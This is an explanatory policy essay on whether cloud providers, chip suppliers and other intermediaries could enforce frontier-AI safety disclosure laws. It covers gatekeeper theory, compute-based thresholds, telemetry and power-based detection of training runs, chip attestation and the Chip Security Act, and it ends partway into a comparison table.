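# Cloud providers, chip suppliers and other intermediaries as gatekeepers for AI safety disclosure

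## What a gatekeeper is and who could be one for AI

In regulation, a gatekeeper is a private party that can stop or expose someone else's breach of the law, by withholding its service or reporting the breach, and is legally required to do so. A familiar example is the accountant whose signature a listed company needs on its annual report. California, New York and the European Union now have safety disclosure laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, to publish or file information about the risks of those models. Some researchers also want to enlist as gatekeepers the companies that developers depend on, chiefly those that rent them computers.

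A developer could keep all its offices, staff and bank accounts outside the United States and the EU, train a very large model on rented chips, and sell access online to customers in places such as Los Angeles and New York. It could publish no safety framework, file no test results and ignore letters from the regulator. California's attorney general could sue it, but there might be no foreign court willing to enforce the judgment. The developer would still depend on other companies to provide its chips, process its card payments and carry its app in an app store. Many of those companies have offices and assets in California, so they have a great deal to lose there.

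### Kraakman's four conditions

The standard theory comes from *Gatekeepers* (1986), in which the American law professor Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but did not commit or mainly profit from. His examples included lawyers and accountants with fraudulent clients, and employers who hire people without a right to work. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties "able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers".

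He did not think this a good idea everywhere. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman considered it appropriate. Put in plainer words and applied to the absent developer, they are these:

1. Direct penalties do not deter. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state can practicably impose on the wrongdoer will stop it. California's law, SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, caps the fine at $1 million per violation and reserves it for developers with revenue above $500 million. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, even supposing that somebody can collect it.
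2. Private incentives are too weak. The gatekeeper would not do the job unprompted. A cloud company earns the same rent whether or not its customer has filed a report in Sacramento.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent the breach, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers it could turn to. A refusal achieves nothing if a competitor across the border takes the order the same week.
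4. The gatekeeper can detect the breach at reasonable cost. The number of chips a customer rents is on the invoice. Whether the customer's safety tests were any good is not.

Zittrain notes that Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, since a supplier with policing duties treats everyone with more suspicion and charges them more.

The condition of reliable prevention, which concerns the wrongdoer's alternatives, tends to decide whether gatekeeping works against deliberate evasion. In a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) wrote that the success of gatekeeping against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". A developer that ignores a regulator's letters is acting deliberately, so for AI the number of rival suppliers matters more than almost anything else about an intermediary.

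Disclosure fits the theory a little awkwardly. An accountant can stop a fraudulent share offering by refusing a signature it needs to go ahead, but a developer needs nobody's help to withhold a safety report. Cutting off the developer's chips penalizes it for not reporting but does not produce the report, and the penalty works only while the developer still needs the service. Developers could need computing power for a long time, because a finished model uses chips every time someone runs it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, points out that the companies that allocate clusters of chips for training also handle users' requests afterwards, and that the same identity checks and record-keeping could in principle apply at both stages.

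More generally, Tuch, in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, calls such regimes difficult, perhaps impossible, to justify to policymakers who are wary of new liability. Anyone who proposes one has to show that, combined with the liability of the company and its managers, it deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives. This objection applies fully to a developer in San Francisco, because the state can fine the company and question its directors, and a duty on its cloud provider would add cost for little gain. The objection is much weaker for the absent developer, since there is hardly any direct liability in that case. But a cloud provider cannot tell the two apart without checking both, so well-behaved customers pay for checks aimed at someone else.

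### Whistleblowers, bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman distinguished several roles for an outside party, which Zittrain summarises. A whistleblower alerts the authorities when it detects possible wrongdoing. A bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test. A chaperone watches and influences what a client does over a long and close relationship. In his 1986 article, Kraakman contrasted whistleblowers with gatekeepers proper, who withhold support, whereas Zittrain counts whistleblowing among the gatekeeper's roles. The wider usage suits AI better because several of the proposals for cloud providers involve only reporting.

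A bouncer needs a list or a rule, but a chaperone needs to understand the client's business and the law that applies to it, which is why lawyers and accountants are the usual candidates. A cloud provider could plausibly work as a bouncer. It would have to become a chaperone to judge whether a developer has properly tested its model for risks such as helping someone make biological weapons, and nothing in its ordinary business of renting out computers prepares it for that.

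The legal standard a gatekeeper is held to matters as much as the job it is given, and two early internet cases show how that standard can backfire. In 1991 a federal court in New York cleared CompuServe, an online service, of liability for a defamatory newsletter in its library, reasoning that CompuServe only distributed material and had no reason to know what the newsletter contained. Four years later a New York state court treated a rival, Prodigy, as a publisher with a heavier responsibility because it screened its message boards. Zittrain recounts that the court acknowledged Prodigy might now prefer to screen less. Congress overrode the decision by statute in 1996.

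Kraakman describes the same perverse incentive in the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's work on corporate crime. A firm will not look hard for wrongdoing if whatever it finds makes its own punishment more likely. He considers the natural remedy to be a duty to take reasonable monitoring steps, with liability only for firms that fail to take them. In AI, a rule that punished cloud providers only for what they knew about their customers would reward providers that avoided finding out.

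### Large firms that police their business partners

Kraakman's gatekeepers were mostly professionals with a peripheral role in a deal. Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, noticed that American regulators had begun to use much bigger companies as gatekeepers. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) calls such a company an enforcer-firm. An agency uses a legal rule, guidance or a court order to make the firm write into its contracts a right to inspect its business partners, and to make it pressure or punish those it catches breaking the law.

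His cases come from four industries. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, holds technology companies such as Facebook and Google responsible for how outside developers and service providers treat users' privacy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a court-approved settlement obliged BP to audit the companies that operate offshore platforms for it. The Food and Drug Administration expects Pfizer to ensure that its suppliers and outside laboratories follow the agency's safety rules. An order of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires American Express to monitor the debt collectors and call centres it works with for deceptive practices.

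Van Loo focuses on which firm depends on the other. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission made Facebook hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy compliance. The auditor's main sanction was to withhold its signature, and Facebook could respond by hiring another auditor. By contrast, an enforcer-firm is usually a client of the companies it polices, or at least a partner they cannot do without, so losing it can ruin them.

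Some AI intermediaries fit Van Loo's model better than others. An app store comes close, because the developer needs the store far more than the store needs any one developer. A cloud company that resells a developer's AI model to business customers also fits, because it is the developer's client. But a cloud company that rents chips to a developer is a seller, and the developer's money pays for its data centres. It has power over the developer only when large clusters are scarce, because otherwise the developer will go to another provider rather than answer its questions.

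Van Loo sees two advantages. A regulator already supervises the big firms, so it does not need to build oversight of a new profession, and it can reach many small companies through a few big ones. He also warns that this policing happens with little transparency or opportunity for public comment, and that courts are unlikely to overturn it. He considers the model too new and too little studied to endorse.

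### The AI supply chain

An intermediary is any company that stands between a developer and something it needs, whether or not the law makes that company a gatekeeper. An AI developer depends on many intermediaries.

| Intermediary | What it supplies | How many rivals it has |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | The design of AI chips and the software to program them | Few. Nvidia leads; AMD, Google, Amazon and, in China, Huawei also design them |
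| Foundry | The manufacture of the chips | Very few. TSMC of Taiwan makes most advanced ones; Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC trail it |
| Server maker | Chips assembled into working machines | Perhaps a dozen large ones, such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro |
| Compute provider | Rented access to AI chips | Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest, with many smaller ones in many countries |
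| Model host | A place from which others can download or run a model | One dominant site, Hugging Face, though anybody with a server can host a file |
| App store | Access to phone users | Two outside China, Apple's and Google's; a website gets round both |
| Payment firm | Collection of customers' money | Two dominant card networks outside China, Visa and Mastercard, with many processors underneath |
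| Auditor | An outside opinion on a company's accounts or its models | Four large accounting firms; a small group of specialist AI evaluators |

The companies with the fewest competitors know the least about what AI developers are doing. A foundry knows who ordered a batch of chips but not what they will be used to compute. A chip designer usually sells to a server maker or a cloud company, and its leverage over a particular chip drops sharply once the chip has shipped. A compute provider has more competitors, but it knows who is renting chips, how many, and for how long. App stores and payment firms know a developer's trading name and roughly what it earns from the customers they bring, but they become involved only after the model exists.

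An auditor could see the most, since it can ask for test results and internal documents, but it first has to be given access to the company. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's backers dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million at the same time.

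Legal scholars who study share offerings doubt that having many intermediaries ensures that one will catch what the others miss. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities fraud, faults earlier work for assuming a single gatekeeper per deal, when in practice there are several that depend on one another. Tuch describes how these arrangements develop gaps as well as overlaps. In AI, a chip designer might leave the checking to the cloud company, while the cloud company assumes that nobody could have bought so many chips without a check further up the supply chain.

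Most proposals name the compute provider as the gatekeeper. According to *Beyond Training*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim want the US government to impose a know-your-customer (KYC) duty on compute providers that serve advanced AI development, modeled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. A company under such a duty must establish who its customer is, who owns that customer and, in some versions, what the customer does with the service. Later work by Heim and others gives compute providers four roles, from record-keeper to enforcer. *Beyond Training* also cites Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models have made this approach partly obsolete. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run it, and no small group of cloud companies controls who does.

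### Compute and the legal thresholds

Compute is the computation used to train or run a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Legislators like compute as a measure because it is a number, it roughly tracks capability among models of the same generation, and a developer can estimate it before training starts.

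A common rule of thumb for today's language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active for each piece of text, and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. A model with one trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That puts it just above the line in California and New York, which lies at 10^26 operations. The EU's line is ten times lower, at 10^25.

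A training run of 10^26 operations is a large enough order for a cloud provider's sales department to notice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip of the 2023 generation, can do about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and large training runs get perhaps 40% of that. Reaching 10^26 would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. Newer chips reduce this considerably, but the order would still be noticeable. At 10^25, the same cluster would finish in about ten days, and the provider could much more easily mistake the run for other work.

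Compute alone does not determine whether a customer falls under SB 53. The law adds up the compute used for the original training run and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, some of which may take place at a different provider. Its heaviest duties also depend on whether the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which no cloud company can look up for a private group abroad. The legislature seems to have recognized part of this problem. The act requires the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to these definitions, to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who meets them, as a gatekeeper would need to do.

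### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone, anywhere, who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a short transparency report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

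Developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Developers must follow the framework and review it every year. In their transparency reports, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Only these large developers face the civil penalty. California would therefore require a transparency report from a foreign company with a very large model and modest sales, but the company would face no penalty under the act's penalty clause for withholding it.

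*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. If a developer files nothing, those bodies have no claims to verify.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Both states require the same frameworks and transparency reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report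 an incident, and its fine rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

The more interesting difference for gatekeeping is a filing rule in the bill text from the New York State Senate. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement contains much the same information that a bank asks for when a company opens an account: the developer's name, its addresses and contact persons and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

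Illinois has its own law, SB 315, and Singer and colleagues count the state's framework among those that SB 53 inspired. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Much of this information goes to the Commission's AI Office and never reaches the public. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so in theory the EU needs far less help from third parties than California does. But the EU would find it as hard as California to collect a fine from a company with no assets in its territory.

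SB 53 places no duties on a developer's suppliers. A cloud provider can rent 30,000 chips to a company that has never filed a disclosure without violating the act.

### Three duties an intermediary could have

A legislature could change this by requiring the intermediary to report the customer, to demand proof that the customer has disclosed, or to refuse it service.

Reporting is the least demanding role for an intermediary. The cloud provider tells the regulator that a certain company is renting enough chips to cross the threshold, and the regulator decides what to do next. This helps when the regulator didn't know about the developer, but much less when the developer is already ignoring the regulator's letters. Reporting also raises a drafting problem, which Tuch discusses in relation to a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels that gatekeepers in finance report any suspicion of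 wrongdoing and receive immunity in return. Tuch argues that broad immunity gives a firm less reason to keep checking once it has sent its report, while under narrow immunity reporting takes effort and may even count against the firm later, as evidence that it knew of warning signs.

A duty to demand proof would require the provider to refuse a computing cluster to any developer that hasn't made the required filing. This duty is easy to carry out when the proof is easy to check. Anyone can see whether a developer has put a safety framework on its website, and providers could check for New York's disclosure statement if the new office published a list of the companies that have filed. The provider would learn only that a document exists, not whether it is truthful. It would also have to take the customer's word on some points, especially revenue, so a developer determined to stay hidden could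 claim to be below the legal threshold.

Refusal is Kraakman's original tool. It is the only one of these duties that hurts the developer directly, and it does the most damage when the provider makes a mistake. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that strict liability makes online gatekeepers overcautious. A cloud company that faced a heavy fine for every bad customer would probably turn away foreign start-ups and university laboratories rather than investigate them.

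The duties can also work in sequence. Providers report every customer above a certain size, the regulator decides which of them have failed to disclose, and providers refuse service only to those on the regulator's list. Providers then do not have to judge a customer's safety framework or estimate its revenue. The scheme does depend on the regulator acting quickly, because a three-month training run leaves it little time.

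## What cloud providers and chips can reveal about AI training

A duty to report customers above a certain size depends on compute providers being able to tell who is training a very large model. They largely can, using data they already collect to bill customers and keep their machines running.

### Four roles for a compute provider

The idea of using such data for oversight goes back to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), in which Egan and Heim proposed bank-style identity checks. They expected the scheme to give the public more oversight of frontier AI and to close a gap in US export controls, which covered the sale of chips but not their rental. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a separate comment by Heim and Egan, points out that a provider can restrict or shut off a customer's access to rented chips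 at any stage, which a company that has sold a chip cannot do.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made the identity check part of a larger scheme in which the provider has four roles.

As a securer, the provider protects the developer's model from theft. Heim and colleagues think ordinary cloud security is adequate against opportunistic thieves but not against state-backed hackers. This role does little for disclosure, since it protects the developer rather than revealing information about it.

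As a record keeper, the provider stores information about who rented which machines and for how long, and gives it to the authorities when the law requires. As a verifier, it compares what customers say with what they do. For example, a customer might claim that it trained several small models and so had no large one to report. The provider would check whether the customer's usage fits that claim and flag it if not. Before giving a developer access to a large cluster, the provider could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government.

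As an enforcer, the provider slows, limits or cuts off a customer's access. Heim and colleagues keep this role separate from verification. A regulator may order a cut-off for its own reasons, and a violation that a provider discovers may call for a different penalty.

Their evidence that this is feasible comes from interviews with six compute providers, the privacy policies of companies such as Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and earlier technical research. They did not test the scheme on real customers. They acknowledge that much of the most advanced AI work happens inside the largest cloud companies or in close partnership with them, and they would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its own chips. But a company that reports on itself is hardly a gatekeeper, so a regulator would want some independent way to check its reports.

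### What a provider already holds

Heim and colleagues list the kinds of data that providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify each one. The table below condenses their list.

| Information | Why the provider has it | What it can reveal | How a customer could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, login locations | To open the account and collect payment | Who the customer claims to be | False details or a front company |
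| Type and number of chips, hours of use | To write the bill | The most computing the customer could have done | Very hard to alter at a single provider |
| Network traffic and power use across the cluster | To keep the service running | Whether the chips are working together, and on what sort of job | By changing how the job runs, usually at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some providers collect it to find faults and improve performance | A closer estimate of the operations performed | By changing how the job runs, usually at a cost in speed |
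| Code, training data and settings | The provider normally has no access | What the model is and how the developer made it | The customer controls it |

The identity data are the least reliable, because a well-funded customer can hide who it is by setting up a company in a third country and paying from a respectable bank account. For customers who want a frontier-sized cluster, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers adopt the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the company's ultimate owner. A provider could afford this because it has few customers of that size.

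The billing data are much better. A customer can lie about its plans, but it can't easily use 30,000 chips while paying for 300.

The provider can also learn something from the network. Chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, so the developer needs fast links between them, and the provider knows which machines it has connected that way. The traffic patterns inside the cluster depend on how the developer has divided the model among the chips. Little data enters or leaves the cluster during the run, whereas a cluster that serves a chatbot exchanges messages with users all day.

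Cloud providers normally cannot inspect their customers' code and data. They design their services to prevent it, and their contracts usually allow it only with the customer's permission, when the law requires it, or when it is necessary to keep the system working properly.

### The size of a 10^26 run

Suppose that a customer trains a model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations on H100 chips, again at 40% of their rated speed. With the exact 16-bit rating of 989 trillion operations per second, the number of chip-hours, meaning one chip working for one hour, is

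10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7.0 × 10^7

or about 70 million. To finish in 100 days, the customer would need some 29,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would owe about $140 million. An H100 server with eight chips peaked at 8.4 kilowatts in tests that *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites, so the servers would draw around 31 megawatts before anybody switched on the cooling. For comparison, Meta used 16,000 H100s for its model Llama 3 405B, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). That model took roughly 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

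Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The chip's 16-bit speed implies only about 38,000, so a regulator should check their number before using it in a rule.

This kind of estimate, called compute accounting, has two versions. The theoretical version multiplies the chips' rated speed by the rental time and an assumed rate of use. The empirical version uses measurements from the machines, such as how busy each chip was and how much data passed through its memory.

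A provider can calculate the theoretical version from a customer's bill alone, but it leaves a wide margin of error. A customer that somehow ran its chips at full speed would reach the threshold in only 28 million chip-hours, or 14 million if it trained with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast. To be certain of catching every customer that reaches the threshold, a provider would have to flag customers at about a fifth of the hours in the example, and many of them would be well below the threshold. The provider can rule out most of those using measurements from the machines. It also has to track how fast each customer is computing, not just the total, because a developer could split a run between providers.

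### Telling training from other work

A customer with 29,000 chips may only be running a popular chatbot on somebody else's model, which wouldn't make it a frontier developer under SB 53. The provider needs a way to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) without reading the customer's code.

Training and inference place different demands on the hardware. During inference, the chips only pass text forward through the model. During training, they also work backward through it to calculate corrections, then update its parameters. The chips in a training cluster take these steps at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* summarises a study of cloud data centres, which found that this left only about 3% slack in the power supply for training, compared with about 21% for inference.

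In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited programs that classified AI workloads with 95% accuracy, mostly on jobs the researchers had run themselves. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Such programs have done better in newer tests, which have also included attempts to evade detection.

The largest of these, Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), uses data that a cloud provider could already collect. Rahman and Tajdari took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including those for power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and the jobs included training language models, mining cryptocurrency and rendering video. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed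 about 1% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs.

If a provider tested 10,000 customers who train nothing, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce 300 false reports. The provider can avoid most of these by first using billing records to find the customers who rent enough chips to matter. If 20 of those customers train nothing, it should expect fewer than one false alarm, and it can call the customer to check.

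These counters are less useful when the developer owns the data centre, because the owner controls the software that reads them and could invent readings or replay old ones from a harmless job. Two other teams therefore looked at electricity use, which an inspector can measure from outside the computer. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before.

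*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training with one meter on the power supply to a whole facility, since an inspector can't put a probe on each of 29,000 chips. A training run repeats its cycle of computing and communicating about once a second, though the pace drifts when a chip overheats or a network link gets congested. The method tracks this rhythm using a technique from passive sonar, and the meter has to take only two readings a second. When the operator made no effort to hide, the method caught at least 96% of training runs in five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. All the data came from a simulation, however, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

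Developers can disguise training, but doing so slows it down or takes more compute. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or limiting the chips' speed. Their classifier averaged 92% accuracy on types of disguise it had never seen, but only 43% on the hardest. Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble detecting a method that updates only a small part of the model and mixes those updates with ordinary inference. Their four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step widely. This hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small training experiments, the developer also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. A developer that only wanted to avoid publishing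 a safety framework would spend far less by publishing one. The expense would be less of a deterrent if the developer was also evading sanctions.

None of these tests involved anything like a frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. None of the three tests treated reinforcement learning as a separate category either, a gap that may matter more every year. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts is inference, so a classifier could easily mistake much of reinforcement learning for a busy chatbot, even though SB 53 counts that compute towards its threshold.

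### Evidence from the chip itself

If the developer owns the machines, or the cloud provider is in a country that doesn't cooperate, a regulator may not be able to rely on the provider. The chips are then the remaining source of information, provided their owner can't falsify what they send.

The usual solution is attestation, a signed statement from the chip that others can check. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. This fails if someone extracts the secret key.

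Attestation makes it possible to check a chip's location by timing a signal:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the owner can't make light go faster. The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature prevents another computer near the server from answering instead.

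Response times can locate a chip precisely enough for export controls. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in China. A missing response is harder to interpret, because the chip may be broken, switched off or smuggled.

Nvidia has built a system of this type. According to a Reuters report relayed by TechRound, the system times signals between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers, and Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features than earlier generations. The software was optional when Nvidia presented it in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, so a smuggler could choose not to install it. By May 2026 Nvidia was offering the wider monitoring service,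 Fleet Intelligence, free to owners of its three latest generations of data-centre chips (Converge Digest, 2026).

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. That would be enough for three or four clusters of the size in the example above.

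Chips could in principle also sign records of their use. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector could later pick some chips and check whether their fingerprints match the record. Many recent chips, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which keeps code and data secret from the machine's owner and can sign a statement about what ran inside. In 2024 Heim and colleagues hoped that developers could use these environments to prove facts about a training run without revealing anything else, but nobody had yet fully validated the technique in commercial use.

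### The dispute over built-in controls

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China, would turn some of these checks into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, according to a Korean-language report by ZDNet Korea (2026).

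The committee's text requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. It defines the term so broadly that a periodic inspection of the customer's premises counts. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when the inspectors are due can move the chips first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Chip makers would also have to share credible information about diversion with the government (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). This duty to report would make them gatekeepers by law.

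The bill is close to passage. In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose consent it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Commerce Department would then require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for exported advanced chips.

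Nvidia has objected most strongly to controls that would let someone disable a chip remotely. In an August 2025 company blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a "kill switch" or backdoor would be a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile states to find. He compared such plans to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project for encryption hardware with a built-in key for the authorities. Researchers soon found flaws in it. When Nvidia presented its location software that December, it again stressed, in a statement to CNBC reposted by Vietnam Star, that "there is no kill switch".

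On 31 July 2025, days before Reber was writing, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain supposed "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed this chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. The Chip Security Act was still only a bill, so China was questioning Nvidia about a control that no law yet required.

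Making a chip designer a gatekeeper has a drawback. Foreign buyers who suspect that its chips send information to the US government have a reason to buy from Huawei instead, and Huawei's chips would give an American regulator no information.

The security argument is stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks, because a chip can reply to a timing signal without accepting commands from anyone. The industry also made a technical argument, which has since weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private that they could of course do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite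 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But within weeks Nvidia was requiring some of its customers to use such a system.

The bill would help safety disclosure only indirectly, because its test is whether a chip has ended up in a forbidden country. A developer in a friendly country that bought its chips legally, trained an enormous model and filed nothing with California or New York would pass every check.

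### Why a record of a run cannot verify a safety report

Billing records, power readings and chip locations can together reveal a very large training run, including when and in which country it happened, but not whether the developer's safety report is true.

Suppose a developer says it tested whether its new model could help with biological weapons and found little danger. Even a large test might involve only 10,000 questions with answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. For a model with a trillion active parameters, at two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 2 × 10^20 operations. The training run took 500,000 times as many. The provider could not tell from its meters whether the developer had run the test or just used the model normally for a few minutes, because the meters don't show what the questions were about.

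Trusted execution environments could narrow this gap. A developer might use one to prove which test it ran, on which model, and what the score was. But the developer in question here does not cooperate, so it would not supply this proof unless the provider made it a condition of service. Someone with expertise in biology would still have to judge whether the test was a good one.

The limit matters less when a developer has filed nothing, because a regulator can prove that breach without assessing anyone's safety work. The regulator only needs to know that the training run happened and who was behind it. By Kraakman's conditions, a compute provider is well placed to detect this at low cost, but it gains nothing by telling the regulator, so the law would have to require it to report. Refusing service may prevent nothing if the developer can easily find chips elsewhere.

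### Confidentiality

Customers may not want their cloud provider to pass on this information. The size and timing of a cluster can reveal that a new model is coming, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own. Foreign governments that use American cloud services may worry about who else reads the records. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, particularly to public bodies.

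They reply that the basic checks use data that providers already collect, and do not involve the customer's code, training data or model. Providers could often keep the records themselves and release them only when the law requires, with automatic reports only in cases such as very large training runs. Nearly all customers would be too small for the scheme to affect them. The rest would be companies, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals.

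This deals with privacy better than with trade secrets. The number of chips a start-up rents isn't personal data, but its competitors would still like to know it. A customer that rents chips by the hour also hasn't agreed to let the government keep records of its computing. Heim and colleagues would have providers state in their terms of service what they collect and how they use it. That would give customers fair warning, but little choice if every large provider had the same duty.

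More detailed measurements could also help someone steal the model that the regulator wants to know about. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from computers to reconstruct a model's design and even its parameters. A probe that takes ten million readings a second would probably reveal far more than the single meter in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, which needs only two readings a second from the whole building.

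## US proposals that cloud providers report large training runs

In 2024 American officials and legislators tried three times to require compute providers to report on their customers or keep records about them. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, proposed a regulation for cloud companies, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). In August California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI with a section on computing clusters, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In December Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) in Congress. By the end of January 2025 all three had failed or stalled.

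| | BIS proposed rule | SB 1047, cluster section | S.5616 |
|---|---|---|---|
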